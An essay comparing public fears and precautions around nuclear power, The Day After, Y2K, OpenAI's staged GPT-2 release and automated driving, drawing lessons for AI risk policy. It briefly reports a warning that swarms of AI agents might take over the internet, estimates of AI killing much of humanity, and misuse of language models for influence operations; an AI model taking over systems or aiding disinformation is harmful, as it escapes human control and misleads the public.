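In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) estimated how much electricity use fell because of higher prices, and how much more often people died in very cold weather as a result, presumably because they heated their homes less. A research brief with the same title puts the accident's own toll at an estimated 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and 130 projected deaths from radiation. Neidell and colleagues say that if their results hold for all of Japan, higher prices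 probably killed more people than that in four years.

That comparison depends on extending the results to places the researchers had not studied. The abstract of the published version (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021) describes the same chain from prices to deaths but does not repeat the claim that the shutdown killed more people than the accident. People might also have used less heating for other reasons, since the government had urged households to save electricity after the disaster and imported fuel was expensive in those years. But the estimate covers only deaths from higher prices, so it leaves out anyone killed by pollution from the extra fuel.

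Both countries had options other than keeping every reactor open or closing them all. Japan could have checked its reactors a few at a time, or helped poor households pay for heating. A tsunami had just exposed a serious weakness at a Japanese plant, which was a good reason for some inspections but less of a reason to stop every reactor for years. The evacuation, also a precaution, accounted for about 90 per cent of the deaths attributed to the accident. Some evacuation was surely necessary, but rushing frail people out of hospitals and nursing homes was dangerous.

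### Why the results differed

Fear of nuclear war was much more proportionate to the danger than fear of nuclear power was. In the early 1980s, a US defence official suggested that Americans could survive a nuclear war by digging holes and covering them with doors and earth. Viewers of *The Day After* became more pessimistic about survival, and therefore more accurate. Fear of reactors focused on rare accidents. Radiation from one of these, Fukushima, was expected to kill far fewer people than pollution from German coal plants kills.

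The German government could also act on fear at once, because it could close reactors without any other country's agreement. Reagan could not eliminate Soviet missiles without Soviet consent. Most Americans supported a mutual freeze, but just as many doubted that the Soviet Union would honour one. The need for Soviet agreement slowed arms control, but also protected the United States from a hasty mistake. A drastic measure that needs an adversary's consent leaves more time for objections than one a cabinet can adopt in a week.

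The fear in Germany had an organised movement behind it. Fallout from Chernobyl had reached the country in 1986, the Greens had made opposition to nuclear power central to their politics, and a phase-out plan already existed. Fukushima added urgency to a policy that many Germans already favoured. *The Day After* drew more attention to nuclear war for a few weeks, but the Reagan administration opposed a nuclear freeze, even though the House of Representatives had passed a resolution supporting one in May 1983.

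Finally, the harm done by closing reactors was hard to see. Cass Sunstein criticised precautionary thinking for overlooking this kind of risk. People could picture Fukushima, but no doctor could say which German patients would have lived if the reactors had stayed open. In a 2015 survey, more than 81 per cent of Germans supported the phase-out. World Nuclear News' *US study estimates costs of German nuclear phase-out* quotes Jarvis and colleagues on how little the public understands the harm from air pollution. By contrast, the possible harm from disarmament was easy to picture, since its opponents mainly warned of Soviet aggression. Reagan's officials gave the film's audience that warning on the night it was shown.

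### What carries over to AI

The reactions to *The Day After* suggest that a frightening film about AI would get people talking for a few weeks without changing which policies they support. It might also strengthen policies that its makers oppose. Reagan watched *The Day After* and concluded that the country needed a stronger deterrent. A president who watched a film about an AI catastrophe might conclude that the United States must build the most powerful systems before China does.

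The reactor closures show that governments should consider what will replace a technology before they forbid it. If hospitals stop using an AI system that reads scans, tired radiologists will read them, and some patients will die of tumours that the system would have caught, though nobody will know which patients. If one country restricts AI development, some of the work may move abroad, much as Germany replaced part of its lost nuclear output with imports.

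AI resembles nuclear power more than nuclear weapons in that people use it every day and would lose something if it went away. Scrapping a missile gives up only its contribution to deterrence. But most proposals for reducing catastrophic risks from AI would not take away existing products. Requiring a company to test a new model before release is more like inspecting a reactor than closing it, so the German figures are a poor argument against such a requirement.

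The closures look mistaken because researchers can compare the dangers of nuclear power and air pollution, drawing on thousands of reactor-years of experience and many pollution studies. There is no such record for a catastrophe in which people lose control of AI, and informed estimates of the chance that AI will kill a tenth of humanity this century run from about 2 to 12 per cent. Someone who cites Germany to show that people fear AI too much is therefore assuming that the danger is small. The case shows only that fear can be excessive and how much harm it can then do.

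The comparison with nuclear weapons has the opposite weakness, because nobody doubted that atomic bombs could destroy cities after the United States used them on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Hopkins told supporters of deterrence not to waste time disputing how bad a nuclear war would be. Both camps accepted the danger and argued about the remedy. Many people dispute that the worst outcome from AI could happen at all. A film cannot settle that question because its makers have to invent the events, and audiences may reasonably doubt them.

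Still, a full-scale nuclear war had no precedent either. In October 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan announced that smoke and dust from one could darken the sky and freeze crops. His prediction rested on computer models and the study of dust storms on Mars, and other scientists disputed it. Nobody had a record from which to calculate the chance of such a war, and average estimates ranged from one in three in Pittsburgh to one in two in Chicago, but governments negotiated anyway. The lack of a precedent is therefore not enough reason to ignore a danger from AI, but people who warn of one have to explain how it would come about, whereas the bombing of Hiroshima had already made this clear for nuclear weapons.

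## The year 2000 bug and GPT-2: warnings followed by little harm

When a feared harm does not occur, people may have prevented it, it may always have been unlikely, or nobody may have had good reason to expect it. In Edge's *What Is Today's Most Important Unreported Story?* (2000), the economist W. Brian Arthur told a parable in which a German town heard a rumour, just before the year 1000, that rats were coming. The town paid rat preventers a lot of money, saw no rats, and then criticised the preventers for the expense.

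The absence of rats can't show whether the town wasted its money. It would help to know what happened in towns that hired nobody, and what evidence there was for the rumour. A false alarm is a warning that the evidence at the time did not support. A well-founded warning of a one in ten chance of disaster is not a false alarm just because no disaster follows, since that is the expected result nine times out of ten.

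The year 2000 bug, or Y2K, is the best-known modern case of a warning followed by little harm. In *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, Thomas (2017) complains that people now cite Y2K as a reason to ignore expert warnings about dangers such as climate change. People who doubt warnings about AI cite GPT-2, a 2019 language model, in much the same way.

### The fault and the repairs

Early programmers saved expensive computer memory by storing years as two digits, so 1998 became 98. Few expected their programs to still be running in 2000, when a program that compared or subtracted dates could treat 00 as 1900. Some programs failed before 2000 because they handled future dates. For example, an insurer sent renewals for cover running from 1996 to 1900.

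Engineers could rewrite a program to use four-digit years, which was slow because every connected system had to change too. Or they could make it read 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. This was cheaper but only postponed the problem.

People worried most about chips embedded in lifts, power stations and factory machines, because nobody knew how many depended on dates. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the U.S. Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, recounts that in late 1998 and early 1999 forecasters expected 2 to 3 per cent of embedded chips to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, tests suggested that 0.001 per cent would. If 7 billion embedded systems were in use, as a British government report estimated for 1996, the forecast fell from at least 140 million failures to about 70,000.

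The US Commerce Department estimated that the country spent about $100 billion on Y2K. John Koskinen, who led the American government's effort, estimated worldwide spending at $200 billion (Nextgov, *World spent $200 billion on Y2K fixes, U.S. says*, 2000), but other estimates went as high as $500 billion. Some of this money paid for new computers that organisations would soon have bought anyway.

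Hundreds of systems failed on or after 1 January 2000, mostly in minor ways. A video shop in New York State billed a customer $91,250 for renting a film for 100 years. A botched Y2K repair left the Pentagon unable to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours.

### Italy's quiet New Year

The Australian economist John Quiggin argued in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that most of the money spent on the bug was wasted. His main evidence came from places that had done little to prepare. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and its head estimated that only 20 per cent of Italians thought the bug a serious problem. A British task force advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the New Year. Neither country had serious trouble, and small firms and schools that had made no repairs reopened in January with few problems.

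Quiggin also argued that the evidence was available beforehand. The consultancy Gartner had expected 35 per cent of all failures to occur during 1999, as programs began handling dates in 2000. On that estimate, 2000 would bring only about twice as many failures as 1999, and reportedly no critical system had failed in 1999. Quiggin would have repaired the few systems that must never stop, such as aircraft navigation, and left the rest until something went wrong, an approach he called "fix on failure". He had argued in the Australian press in 1999 that the bug might never cause problems.

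Anderson (1999), a computer scientist at Cambridge, reached a similar view three weeks before the date change. *The Millennium Bug* reported on a survey of the university's systems, which ranged from hospital equipment to particle accelerators. The university had repaired or replaced some systems, but none of the bugs it found would have seriously disrupted its work, even if ignored until January.

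People who worked on the repairs reply that the countries that started late benefited from the work of those that started early. The United Nations-sponsored International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) reported that fixing a line of code in business software cost $1 to $2 in 1996 but only a few cents later, once programmers had automated the work. The early starters had also found out which kinds of equipment were safe, so others did not have to test them. The Senate committee adds that multinational companies had repaired their plants abroad, and that many organisations simply turned their clocks back.

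Italy also spent some money on the problem. Thomas cites estimates that in 1999 it spent $97 on Y2K per telephone line, while the United States spent $195. The number of telephone lines is a rough measure of how much a country relied on computers. These figures understate the difference, because most American spending came before 1999.

Quiggin asks why Australia didn't also wait and copy, if waiting worked so well. This is a good question for any one country, but not every country could have waited, because somebody had to write the tools and test the chips. The countries that relied most on computers had the most to lose if the tools came too late.

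Stephen Horn, who chaired the House of Representatives' inquiry, also defended the spending. Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000) reports his argument that company boards would never have let firms squander hundreds of millions of dollars. Quiggin's account of incentives is a convincing answer. A manager who skipped repairs risked a lawsuit if anything broke, while one who overspent could credit the repairs if nothing broke. By 1997 most audit firms had also warned clients that auditors could not approve their accounts without proof that their critical systems would work. Voters rarely reward politicians for preventing disasters, but here lawyers and auditors gave managers a strong reason to prevent one.

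Fix on failure works only if somebody notices the failure. In January 2000, software in nine British hospitals began to miscalculate pregnant women's dates of birth. As a result, more than 150 women received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome, and some at high risk were told they needed no further testing. Thomas says nobody discovered the fault until a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with the condition.

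### How much of the alarm was justified?

Some of the dangers were real, and engineers removed them. In a 1998 test, a Swedish power company set its reactor's computers to 1 January 2000, and they shut the reactor down. About 10 per cent of Visa's card machines could not handle cards that expired after 1999. In *Y2K*, an essay written 25 years after the event, Quiggin agrees that critical systems needed fixing. A software engineer replied that his team had found faults in systems used by laboratories that tested millions of patients in Queensland.

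Fear of mass failure in embedded chips was reasonable in 1998, when few people had tested them, but much less so by the end of 1999. Some organisations checked microwave ovens, though there was never a good case for doing so.

Anderson's forecast gives a rough way to judge the total spending. In July 1998 he put the chance of serious national disruption in Britain, such as a power cut of more than 48 hours or a failure of the banking system, at perhaps 5 per cent. He gave a 20 per cent chance that the bug would do no measurable economic damage. If the only benefit of the $100 billion spent in the United States was to remove a 5 per cent chance of such a disaster, the spending was worthwhile only if the disaster would have cost more than $2 trillion, about a fifth of the country's annual output at the time. By comparison, losing all US output for two days would have cost about $50 billion.

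This calculation understates the value of the repairs because it ignores the smaller failures they prevented and the equipment bought for them, and because Anderson gave his odds when much of the work was already under way. The Senate committee judged that all the spending was necessary, given what people knew in 1998 and early 1999. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that Quiggin was right about much of the spending, though not about the most important systems. A proper evaluation might have shown how much was wasted, but Quiggin found that the Australian government had published only a 17-page report that didn't compare costs and benefits.

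### Withholding GPT-2

GPT-2 led to a much cheaper precaution. On 14 February 2019, the AI company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several paragraphs of coherent text. It had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, but OpenAI released only a version about a twelfth of that size. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that people might use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, or automate abuse, spam and phishing. OpenAI called its decision an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today".

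OpenAI then released larger versions in stages, with 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Between releases, OpenAI and outside researchers looked for signs of misuse. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) reported that people on public forums had discussed misusing GPT-2, but found no evidence that anyone had done so. Most of those people had little technical skill, and their interest, which seemed to come from press coverage of the announcement, had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that the threat from such people was less immediate than OpenAI had thought, but they could not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing.

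Researchers at the Middlebury Institute, however, showed that extremists could train GPT-2 further to write propaganda. When OpenAI released the full model, it also published a detector. The detector caught about 95 per cent of the model's text, but OpenAI considered it too unreliable to use alone.

The delay probably does not explain why so little harm occurred. In a Cornell survey, people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10 and the August version's at 6.72, so a propagandist could have produced nearly as credible text three months before the full release. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had built their own copies of GPT-2. No large disinformation campaign using the model has come to light since the full release, so the harm was probably unlikely from the start.

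But the danger was real. In May 2024, OpenAI said it had disrupted five covert influence operations that used its later, more capable models, although none seemed to have gained a much larger audience as a result. The researchers who worried about GPT-2 correctly predicted what people would try to do with language models, but they expected it too soon and perhaps misjudged how much difference it would make.

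Many researchers objected at the time. The Gradient published *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, and *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) set out a case for release without taking a final position. KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), by a former OpenAI intern, discussed accusations that the company was seeking hype. The digital rights group EFF took no side on whether to withhold the model but criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up. That criticism was fair, because the announcement listed possible misuses but did not estimate how likely any of them was. As a result, there is no forecast to compare with what happened.

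Defenders valued the time the delay provided. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued that AI research could make sustainable progress only if researchers considered misuse before publishing. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the delay as time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), some experts still recommend staged release, though it can fail. In 2022, Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service before releasing the model itself, but the model leaked after 12 days.

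In *Some of All Fears* (Sharp, 2026), the writer Andrew Sharp uses the GPT-2 episode to argue against a new warning from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that swarms of AI agents might soon be able to take over the internet. Amodei co-wrote OpenAI's 2019 announcement, and Sharp says Amodei and his colleagues believed GPT-2 was too dangerous to release.

That is a stronger belief than OpenAI expressed. OpenAI doubted its own decision, worried about spam and fake news rather than a catastrophe, and released the model after looking for misuse and finding little. But Sharp is right that some of the same people overestimated an earlier danger, and it is reasonable to trust them somewhat less for that.

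### How far trust should fall

Suppose someone warns that a harm has a 10 per cent chance of happening. You think it equally likely that they are right or that they are an alarmist and the true chance is 1 per cent. The chance that nothing happens is 90 per cent if they are right and 99 per cent if they are an alarmist. If nothing happens, then by Bayes' rule your confidence that they are right should fall from 50 per cent to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.99), or about 48 per cent. After five independent warnings of this kind with no harm, it should fall to 0.90⁵ / (0.90⁵ + 0.99⁵), or about 38 per cent.

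The table adds two variations. In one, precautions prevent nine tenths of the harm whichever view is right. In the other, the warner puts the chance of harm at 90 per cent, while the alternative is still 1 per cent.

| Warnings followed by no harm | Warner says 10% | Warner says 10%, and precautions work | Warner says 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| One | 48% | just under 50% | 9% |
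| Five | 38% | 49% | 0.001% |

If precautions work, the fact that little went wrong is almost no evidence for or against the original warning. This is why Italy matters so much in the argument about Y2K, and why Quiggin and his critics disagree about how much protection it had. The countries that had few problems also aren't independent tests, because they all used similar equipment. If embedded chips were harmless in Italy, they were probably harmless in Spain as well.

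Five warnings followed by little harm do not justify dismissing the next one. The estimated chance of harm would have started at 5.5 per cent, halfway between 10 and 1 per cent, and fallen only to about 4.4 per cent. Most precautions worthwhile at 5.5 per cent are still worthwhile at 4.4 per cent.

Real people may react more strongly. In 2008, about three quarters of American tornado warnings were false alarms, meaning that no tornado occurred in the area and period they covered. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) tested whether false alarms make later tornadoes more dangerous. It compared deaths and injuries from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in parts of the United States with different false alarm rates, controlling for other influences on casualties. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths from a tornado were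 12 to 29 per cent higher and expected injuries were 14 to 32 per cent higher.

Weather forecasters count a tornado warning as a false alarm if no tornado follows, even if the radar gave them good reason to issue it. People in areas with many false alarms seem to take shelter less often, although a one in four chance of a tornado easily justifies taking shelter for an hour. The study cannot rule out every other difference between areas as a cause, and people hear tornado warnings far more often than warnings of an AI catastrophe. But the study suggests that even a justified warning can lead to deaths later if the predicted harm doesn't occur.

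Forecasters can't solve this problem just by warning less, because they would then miss more tornadoes. They can say how likely the harm is, which protects their credibility when an unlikely harm doesn't occur. Someone who calls a disaster almost certain rightly loses nearly all credibility if it doesn't happen. Thomas admits that people exaggerated the Y2K threat, partly to get organisations to act. The exaggeration may have sped up the repairs, but it also made the whole problem easier to dismiss as a hoax.

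People who warn of a danger could also say in advance what early harm to expect if they are right. Gartner did this for Y2K by forecasting failures during 1999, and Quiggin used that forecast to show that the danger was smaller than people feared.

People who dismiss warnings are more likely to turn out right, because most unlikely harms don't happen. Someone who ignores five independent warnings, each of a genuine 10 per cent risk, has a 59 per cent chance of seeing no harm. A sceptic's record of being right is therefore weak evidence of good judgment unless the sceptic also gave sound reasons in advance, as Quiggin did. Sharp also gives some reasons, such as the offline backups that most large banks keep in case an attack destroys their records. Those reasons deserve more weight than what happened with GPT-2 in judging Amodei's warning.

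## Driver assistance and self-driving cars

Little of the harm that people feared from Y2K and GPT-2 occurred, but automated cars have killed people. Regulators, insurers and companies have counted the crashes, so public opinion can be compared with the data. Driver assistance (Level 2 automation), such as Tesla's Autopilot, steers and brakes but needs a human who watches the road and can take over at any moment. Driverless cars, such as the robotaxis run by Alphabet's Waymo, have nobody at the wheel. Many drivers trust driver assistance too much, while most Americans are afraid of driverless cars, even though Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers do.

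### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel to step in if it made a mistake. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

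The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. When it calculated that a collision was imminent, it delayed braking for a second. Uber had built in this delay to avoid reacting to false alarms and to let the operator take over. Uber had also programmed the car not to brake at full strength if braking could make a crash less severe but not prevent it. The Volvo's own emergency braking might have prevented the collision, but Uber had switched it off because of possible radar interference.

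That left the operator, who was streaming a video on her phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. She looked up about a second before the impact. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and called it a typical effect of automation complacency, or watching an automated system too little to catch its mistakes. Researchers have found such complacency in air traffic control and on aircraft, and it is also a concern when soldiers use AI to choose targets. It tends to get worse as the automation improves, because people stop looking for failures they rarely see.

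Improving a driver-assistance system can make it more dangerous if drivers pay less attention as a result. Suppose a car makes a serious mistake every 1,000 miles, which keeps its driver alert enough to catch all but one in 1,000. They crash once every million miles. An improved version makes a mistake only every 10,000 miles, but its driver has relaxed and misses one in ten. They now crash once every 100,000 miles, ten times as often.

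In *Death By Uber 4*, the forensic psychologist Marc Green objects to the term "automation complacency" because it blames the operator's state of mind. He argues that a loss of vigilance was inevitable after the car had completed the same test route 72 times. The NTSB's summary of the research supports this, concluding that people are very poor at monitoring automation. Watching a video is a much more serious lapse than letting one's mind wander, but a company that knows people are bad at a task shouldn't rely on them to do it as the final safeguard.

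Uber had plenty of warning. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that its test cars had 37 crashes and incidents in the 18 months before Herzberg's death. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and supervisors rarely checked the videos of operators at work. When testing resumed in December 2018, Uber took inexpensive precautions that it could have taken before the crash. It put the second operator back, left the Volvo's emergency braking on and installed cameras that raised an alert when an operator looked away for several seconds.

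The NTSB asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, to require companies to submit a safety assessment before testing on public roads. NHTSA took a weaker step in 2021 by ordering companies to report crashes involving driverless cars or driver assistance.

### Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot relies on ordinary car buyers to watch the road, whereas in Tempe that was a professional's job. NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in 2021 after Teslas hit emergency vehicles at the roadside, and published its findings in *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024).

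Investigators reviewed 956 crashes between January 2018 and August 2023 in which Tesla's Autopilot was allegedly on. They set aside 377 because the evidence was unclear, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was not fully in use. The worst group was 211 crashes in which the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Thirteen of these crashes killed a total of 14 people.

Most of the drivers had time to react. In 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard before impact. It was at least five seconds in 59 cases and at least ten in 19. Among 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, 82 per cent of drivers braked less than a second before the crash or not at all. Yet the drivers had passed Tesla's attention checks.

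NHTSA compared Autopilot with similar systems from other carmakers and called Tesla an outlier because it combined weak checks on the driver with few limits on what the system would do. Rival systems let the driver make a steering correction and then carried on, but Autopilot switched off its steering when the driver turned the wheel, so drivers would soon learn to leave the wheel alone.

NHTSA showed that many drivers relied on Autopilot in situations it could not handle, and that some of them died as a result. It could not show whether Autopilot makes driving more dangerous overall, because it had no reliable crash rate to compare with ordinary driving. Tesla hears mainly about crashes severe enough to set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags go off in only 18 per cent of the crashes that American police record.

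### What a name suggests

In *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, describes its survey of about 600 regular users of driver assistance. Fifty-three per cent of Cadillac Super Cruise users said they were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving, as did 42 per cent of Autopilot users but only 12 per cent of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users.

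The institute thought marketing was partly responsible. Advertisements for Super Cruise showed drivers taking their hands off the wheel to clap along to a song, and the name Autopilot brings airliners to mind, while "Assist" implies that the human is still driving. But Super Cruise does allow hands-free driving, and *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* warns in its abstract that the three groups of owners differed in other ways. For example, most Super Cruise owners were men over 50.

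An earlier survey by the institute is better evidence about names. The Truth About Cars' *Some Drivers Still Oblivious About Automated Systems, IIHS Faults the Name Game* (2019) reports that the survey asked more than 2,000 drivers what they thought five systems could do, going by their names. All five systems needed constant supervision, but 48 per cent of drivers thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using "Autopilot". No more than 33 per cent thought so for any other name.

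Regulators have dealt with Autopilot's design more than its name. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States, for a software update that added warnings. When NHTSA closed its investigation the following April, it described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. It opened a new inquiry at the same time because cars with the update were still crashing, Quartz reported. California's motor vehicle department ruled in December 2025 that Tesla's use of the name had misled consumers, and early in 2026 Tesla stopped using it in its marketing there, after about a decade of use.

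### Fear of driverless cars

The American Automobile Association (AAA) has asked drivers nearly every year whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle. The results up to 2019 come from Korosec's *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (2018), Insurance Journal's *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles* (2018) and *Who's Afraid of Self-Driving Cars?*; the later results come from Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars*, CollisionWeek's *AAA Survey Says Fear of Self-Driving Cars Persists* (2024) and Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*.

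| Survey | Drivers afraid |
|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% |
| December 2017 | 63% |
| Spring 2018 | 73% |
| 2019 | 71% |
| 2022 | 55% |
| January 2023 | 68% |
| 2024 | 66% |
| 2025 | about 60% |

Fear rose by ten points after the Tempe crash, as the availability heuristic would predict. The 13-point jump between 2022 and 2023 is harder to explain, because no driverless car had been in a comparable crash. An AAA official quoted in WTOP's *AAA* (2023) pointed to well-known crashes in which drivers had relied too much on the technology already in their cars. If the official is right, too much trust in driver assistance helped make people afraid of driverless cars.

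The same 2023 survey found both mistakes. Sixty-eight per cent of drivers were afraid of self-driving cars, but 22 per cent expected systems with names like Autopilot to drive without supervision. AASHTO Journal's *AAA* reports that nearly one in ten thought they could buy a car that would drive itself while they slept, although no such car was on sale. The fearful drivers and the 22 per cent may have been different people, since the two groups add up to only 90 per cent.

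Attitudes toward driver assistance and self-driving cars have since diverged further. AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) reports that drivers came to trust Level 2 systems more and regard them as safer, but became less comfortable with robotaxis.

When Pew surveyed 5,119 Americans in February 2026, 71 per cent said they would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car. Among those who had already ridden in one, 40 per cent said they would be very or extremely comfortable, compared with 5 per cent of those who had not (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*). Some of that gap must exist because people who are nervous about driverless cars avoid riding in them.

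A few smooth rides are poor evidence that a robotaxi is safe. Human drivers in the cities where Waymo operates have a crash with a serious injury about once every five million miles, so even a robotaxi ten times worse would complete nearly every trip without one. A passenger who relaxes after three rides is reasoning much as a Tesla owner does after a month of uneventful commuting, although the passenger's conclusion happens to be closer to the truth.

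Living near robotaxis has not made people confident either. *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that most of the 1,280 Los Angeles County residents surveyed doubted the safety of services such as Waymo, and only 5 per cent had used one in the previous year. In Britain, 73 per cent of people were uneasy about driverless cars, the highest share among the countries in YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* (November 2026).

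These questions ask about driverless cars in general, and some automated driving systems drive very badly. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested an open-source system called Autoware.Universe in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. It had only six of the 14 driving skills they looked for and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. It is sensible to refuse to get into an unspecified driverless car, but the same fear is harder to defend when it concerns a particular service with a long record.

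### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but still hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented what happened. Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country two days later. In 2024 it admitted giving federal investigators a false report that left out the dragging, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis that December, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise.

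The suspension was a reasonable response to a real fault and to a company that regulators could no longer trust. It was also narrow, since California let Waymo keep operating, whereas Germany decided to close all its reactors after Fukushima. The public seems to have taken the crash calmly too, since AAA's next survey found slightly less fear than the previous one. The main drawback was the loss of a competitor to Waymo, but General Motors also blamed the expense of the business, so the suspension may only have hastened the company's end.

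### Waymo's record

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo publishes their crash rates beside an estimate for human drivers in the same places. Waymo counts every crash of a given severity, whoever was at fault.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
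| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The figures for Waymo come from the crash reports that NHTSA requires. The figures for human drivers come from police records in the counties where Waymo operates, and cover passenger vehicles on similar roads, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, because busy districts have more crashes. It also raises the human injury rate because NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to the police.

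That last adjustment favours Waymo, but not by much. Without it, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6, and Waymo's would still be 74 per cent lower. The choice of city matters about as much, since the reduction in injury crashes is 90 per cent in San Francisco and 65 per cent in Los Angeles.

The serious-injury figure rests on very few events. Waymo had about three such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. If Waymo had simply been lucky and nine was the number to expect over that distance, the reduction would still be about 84 per cent. (Waymo leaves out cases whose police reports it has not yet obtained, so the count could rise.)

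*Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) describes a letter to the US Senate in which Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, raised several objections. One is that 45 per cent of Waymo's crashes involve a car with no passengers, so there are fewer people to hurt. This must explain part of the reduction in injuries, but it can't explain why Waymo's cars injured pedestrians in only seven crashes when human drivers would have done so in 93.

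The group also complained that about 80 per cent of Waymo's crashes are rear-end collisions, compared with about 30 per cent nationally. On Waymo's figures for crashes with injuries, its cars had 88 rear-end collisions where 169 were expected, and 15 collisions at junctions where 404 were expected. Rear-end collisions therefore make up a much larger share of the total, even though there were about half as many as expected. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which compares the types of crash that driverless cars and humans have, finds that its results are consistent with the studies of Waymo's crash rates.

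*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90 per cent fewer than people driving the latest models, so the age of people's cars seems to explain little of the difference. The reinsurer Swiss Re did the study with Waymo, so it isn't fully independent, but insurance claims don't depend on whether anyone called the police.

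We have no good comparison between Waymo and sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles those drivers cover. If drunk, tired and distracted people caused half of all serious crashes while driving very few of the miles, the rate for everyone else would be about 0.1 serious crashes per million miles, still roughly nine times Waymo's.

The campaigners are right that Waymo's mileage is small for judging deaths. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American rate at 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles in 2022. At that rate, human drivers would cause between three and four deaths over Waymo's whole distance, which is too few for a confident comparison. Quartz (2026) adds that Waymo's figures come only from urban roads it has mapped in advance, so they are little evidence of how its cars would cope with a blizzard in Minnesota.

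Crash statistics also miss some kinds of bad driving. A Waymo car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026, and others have driven past stopped school buses as children got on or off. These failures matter, but the more than 800 injury crashes avoided far outweigh them. People who think a Waymo is more dangerous than an ordinary car in the cities where Waymo operates are overestimating the risk.

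### How many lives does waiting cost?

Overestimating the danger could kill people if it keeps safer cars off the road. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, tried to measure this in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared allowing driverless cars once they were 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 per cent safer. They did this under many assumptions about how quickly people would adopt the cars and how quickly the cars would improve.

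The early start saved more lives in nearly every case in the short run and in every case in the long run. The difference sometimes reached hundreds of thousands of lives within the first decades and more than half a million later.

The number of lives driverless cars save in a year is roughly the number of road deaths, times the share of driving the cars do, times how much safer they are. About 40,000 people a year die on American roads. If driverless cars did 5 per cent of the driving and were 10 per cent safer, they would save only 200 lives a year. Kalra and Groves get large totals because cars introduced earlier become common earlier, and because they assumed that the cars improve with experience on the road.

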